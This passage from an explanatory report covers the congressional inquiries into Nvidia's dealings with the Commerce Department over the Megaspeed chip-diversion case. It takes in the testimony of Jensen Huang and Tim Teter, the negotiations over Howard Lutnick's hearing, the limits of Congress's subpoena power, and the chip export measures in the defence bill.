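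Most of the other inquiries began after the scandal broke in November. On 12 November, the top Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Their committees handle tariffs, so the 25% payment on H200 sales is a more natural subject for them than the Entity List. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) gives the deadlines several House members set.

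| Who | Party | What they want | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Banking Committee, under Tim Scott | Both | Public testimony from Huang and Lutnick; Nvidia's records | Huang on 3 December, Lutnick on 17 December |
| Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, House | Democrats | Documents and written answers from Lutnick on Nvidia's contacts with investigators | 1 December |
| Brett Guthrie, chairman of House Energy and Commerce | Republican | Briefings from Nvidia and from Commerce officials | 2 December |
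| Brian Mast, chairman of House Foreign Affairs | Republican | Information on Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, alleged smuggling and export licences | No deadline known |
| Top members on Senate Finance and House Ways and Means | Democrats | An account of the administration's dealings with Nvidia | Opened 12 November |
| Three senior House Democrats | Democrats | Cantor Fitzgerald's records on Nvidia and the Lutnick family's interests | Letter of 17 November |

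Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked the most detailed questions about Commerce, in a letter to Lutnick dated 19 November. They asked whether Nvidia had received non-public information about the evidence, the targets or possible penalties in the Megaspeed case. They also asked whether Lutnick had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia, whether anyone at Commerce had objected to Jeffrey Kessler's involvement, and when and why the case moved to the Justice Department. No answers were public by 8 December.

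One of their questions was whether Kessler had authorised Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to approach the investigators. A Commerce official told Newsweek in November that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. This only partly answers the question, because it doesn't rule out a hint or a misunderstanding between the two men.

House Republicans have focused more on Nvidia. After releasing the transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December, Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls. They also questioned whether Huang had directed the company to act improperly for Megaspeed. But Mast has said lawmakers have questions for Kessler too, and other Republicans, including Senator John Kennedy and Representative Bill Huizenga,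 have asked Lutnick to explain himself. Kennedy sits on the Banking Committee, so he can question Lutnick directly on 17 December.

### What did Jensen Huang's testimony add?

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November, the day Commerce listed Megaspeed. Two House committees questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

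At the public hearing, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He did not concede that Megaspeed had smuggled any of them. In his written testimony, he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that recent press reports had raised further questions which Nvidia would continue to investigate (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His testimony was noticeably less confident than Nvidia's earlier assurances about its inspections.

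He also said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would divert them. This is narrower than a denial that Nvidia's chips reached China through its customers. It covers only what Nvidia believed, so it would be true even if the company had been careless. It also covers only Nvidia's own sales, and Megaspeed bought most of its servers from Aivres and other manufacturers. Huang did not explain in his written statement why Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025 if he did not suspect it of diversion.

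Huang wrote that he had never received a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang, meaning a warning from the US government that a foreign service might be targeting him. If so, officials circulated a memo about his relationship with her to cabinet members without briefing him. They may have been protecting the surveillance or the criminal case. But even without a briefing, Nvidia had reason to be careful with Megaspeed, because BIS had raised its own concerns with the company after the September 2024 inspection.

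Nvidia has made some changes relevant to chip diversion. Huang listed a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Megaspeed was such a customer, and the software might have shown where its missing Blackwells were if the chips were switched on and connected.

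Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, brought up Teter's work with Commerce on draft export rules. He said Teter had testified the day before that he had shared drafts with ByteDance as well as Alibaba (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed or discouraged it from doing so. His testimony is evidence against the theory that Nvidia lobbied to keep a customer off the list, but it covers only his own contacts. Lutnick also dealt directly with Jensen Huang, and the public record does not establish whether the two discussed a listing.

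Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in her opening statement that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang could say little about that because the Commerce Department had made the disputed decisions. Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter, and he and Warren said they were open to subpoenaing the company's entire board.

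### When will Lutnick testify?

Lutnick is due to testify in public to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The date and format changed several times:

- **13 November:** A US official said Lutnick had agreed to appear on 10 December, as reported in CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*.
- **1 December:** After Lutnick backed out, Scott indicated that he might issue a subpoena, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026).
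- **2 December, daytime:** Lutnick had agreed to a transcribed interview on 17 December instead, behind closed doors.
- **2 December, evening:** He accepted a public hearing on the same day.
- **3 December:** The committee authorised Scott to subpoena him if he does not appear.

*How Lutnick went from "no" to "LFG" on Jensen Huang testimony* (Kight, 2026) reports that on 2 December Scott spoke to Lutnick by phone several times, repeating that he was willing to use a subpoena, and then called the White House's director of legislative affairs. Within half an hour, before telling Scott that he agreed, Lutnick wrote on X that he had "nothing to hide" and would see the senators on the 17th. The White House had at first told Lutnick not to attend, so Scott's call to the White House probably mattered more than his calls to Lutnick.

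The next day the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick had agreed to testify "voluntarily" and to answer the committee's questions. Nobody had served him with a subpoena, but he agreed under the threat of one.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the vote during Huang's hearing, citing the earlier change of date. The committee authorized the subpoena by voice vote with no audible opposition. Scott can now issue it without asking the committee again, but only if Lutnick fails to appear. Some headlines wrongly implied that the committee had already subpoenaed him.

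A public hearing is not clearly better than the interview Lutnick had first arranged. Bardella (2026), a former House Oversight Committee aide, argued in the commentary *A Closed-Door Interview Isn't Oversight. Put Howard Lutnick Under Oath in Public* that without cameras a witness faces no public consequences for dodging a question, and that a transcript appears only after attention has moved on. Those are real disadvantages, but a long interview gives questioners time to follow up, while senators at a hearing usually get a few minutes each and often spend them on speeches. Huang, for example, barely spoke during Tillis's six minutes, according to the blog post *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). The most detailed testimony so far on Nvidia's work with Commerce came from Teter's closed interview, and the House chairmen published that transcript within five days.

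As of 8 December, the 17 December date still stood, but the committee had not announced how the questioning would work. If each senator gets only one short round, precise questions would help. Lutnick could answer a general question about the delay by talking about trade policy. He would find it harder to avoid a question about whether any department formally proposed Megaspeed to the End-User Review Committee, and on what date.

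### What can Congress compel?

A committee can subpoena testimony and documents, but the majority controls that power, so Lutnick could leave the Democrats' November letters unanswered. Democrats will gain subpoena power in January 2027, when they take control of both chambers after winning the midterm elections. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that subpoenas for Kessler and other senior officials could help establish who took part in the decision not to blacklist Megaspeed sooner.

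The minority already has one useful right. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires Commerce to give the committees that oversee export rules information it has obtained under those rules, including licence applications, when either the chairman or the top minority member asks for it. Warren is the top minority member on Senate Banking, and Meeks is on House Foreign Affairs. The right covers what companies told BIS more clearly than what officials told one another, so it could help establish what Commerce knew about Megaspeed's purchases, but probably not why Lutnick did not act.

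Subpoenas are weaker against a cabinet secretary than against a company. If Lutnick defied one, the Senate could hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and administrations rarely charge their own officials for withholding information the president wants kept secret. The law that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court generally doesn't cover officials who refuse on the government's behalf. Nvidia's directors would have no such protection. Even if Lutnick appears, he may decline to describe what Trump told him in private.

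Congress has no vote on the End-User Review Committee, and a Senate committee cannot order BIS to list a company. Congress can change the list only by passing a law, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The defence act of December 2019 is a partial precedent. It restricted Commerce's power to take Huawei off the Entity List, but Commerce had already listed the company.

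Lawmakers have other ways to apply pressure. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat on the Banking Committee, is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce, and has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. Cutting BIS's funding could backfire because its inspectors look for diverted chips, but Congress could cut the budget of the secretary's own office instead. Some lawmakers have also suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick or removing him from office. Congress can remove him only by impeachment, and conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

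### Would the pending bills have made a difference?

The chip measures, which predate the scandal, are part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The same week, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to that measure and two others.

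Scott endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. His was the last approval that the negotiators needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It describes the three measures as follows:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
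- **The Chip Security Act** would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

The ban on Blackwell sales would mostly turn existing policy into law, so Trump could not reverse it alone. The 30-day review would not have affected Megaspeed because its suppliers generally needed no licence, at least if its registered ownership was genuine. The review matters more for H200s. If Congress has to pass a joint resolution to block a licence, as it does with foreign arms sales, the president could veto that too.

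The Chip Security Act is the bill that most directly addresses chip diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could choose among several methods, including network location checks and periodic on-site audits.

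Rehman objects that an owner who expects a periodic audit can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and an owner could also move equipment after an audit, which was the worry about the boxes in Malaysia. Location checks would provide better evidence, but they only work on chips that are running.

Better evidence would not necessarily have ended the delay, since officials at four other departments reportedly thought they already had enough to list Megaspeed. A signal from a server in Shenzhen would have made it harder for Commerce to ask for more information, but the act as described would not have given the department a deadline for acting on it.

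None of the three measures, as Faisal describes them, would force a decision on a suspected diverter. A 2024 House bill, HR 7151, was meant to speed up Entity List decisions, but it never became law. Faster votes would have been only part of the remedy, because a law aimed at this kind of delay would also need to set deadlines for circulating a proposal and publishing the rule.

The Global Magnitsky Act, which covers human rights abuses and corruption, lets the chairman and top minority member of certain committees jointly ask the president whether a foreign person meets the test for sanctions. The president has 120 days to answer. A similar rule for the Entity List would have let Scott and Warren ask about Megaspeed after Cotton's letter. Commerce could still have refused to list the company, but it would have had to answer by early 2026.

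The defence bill could still change. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act. A veto is possible but risky for the president, because Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of an earlier defence bill.
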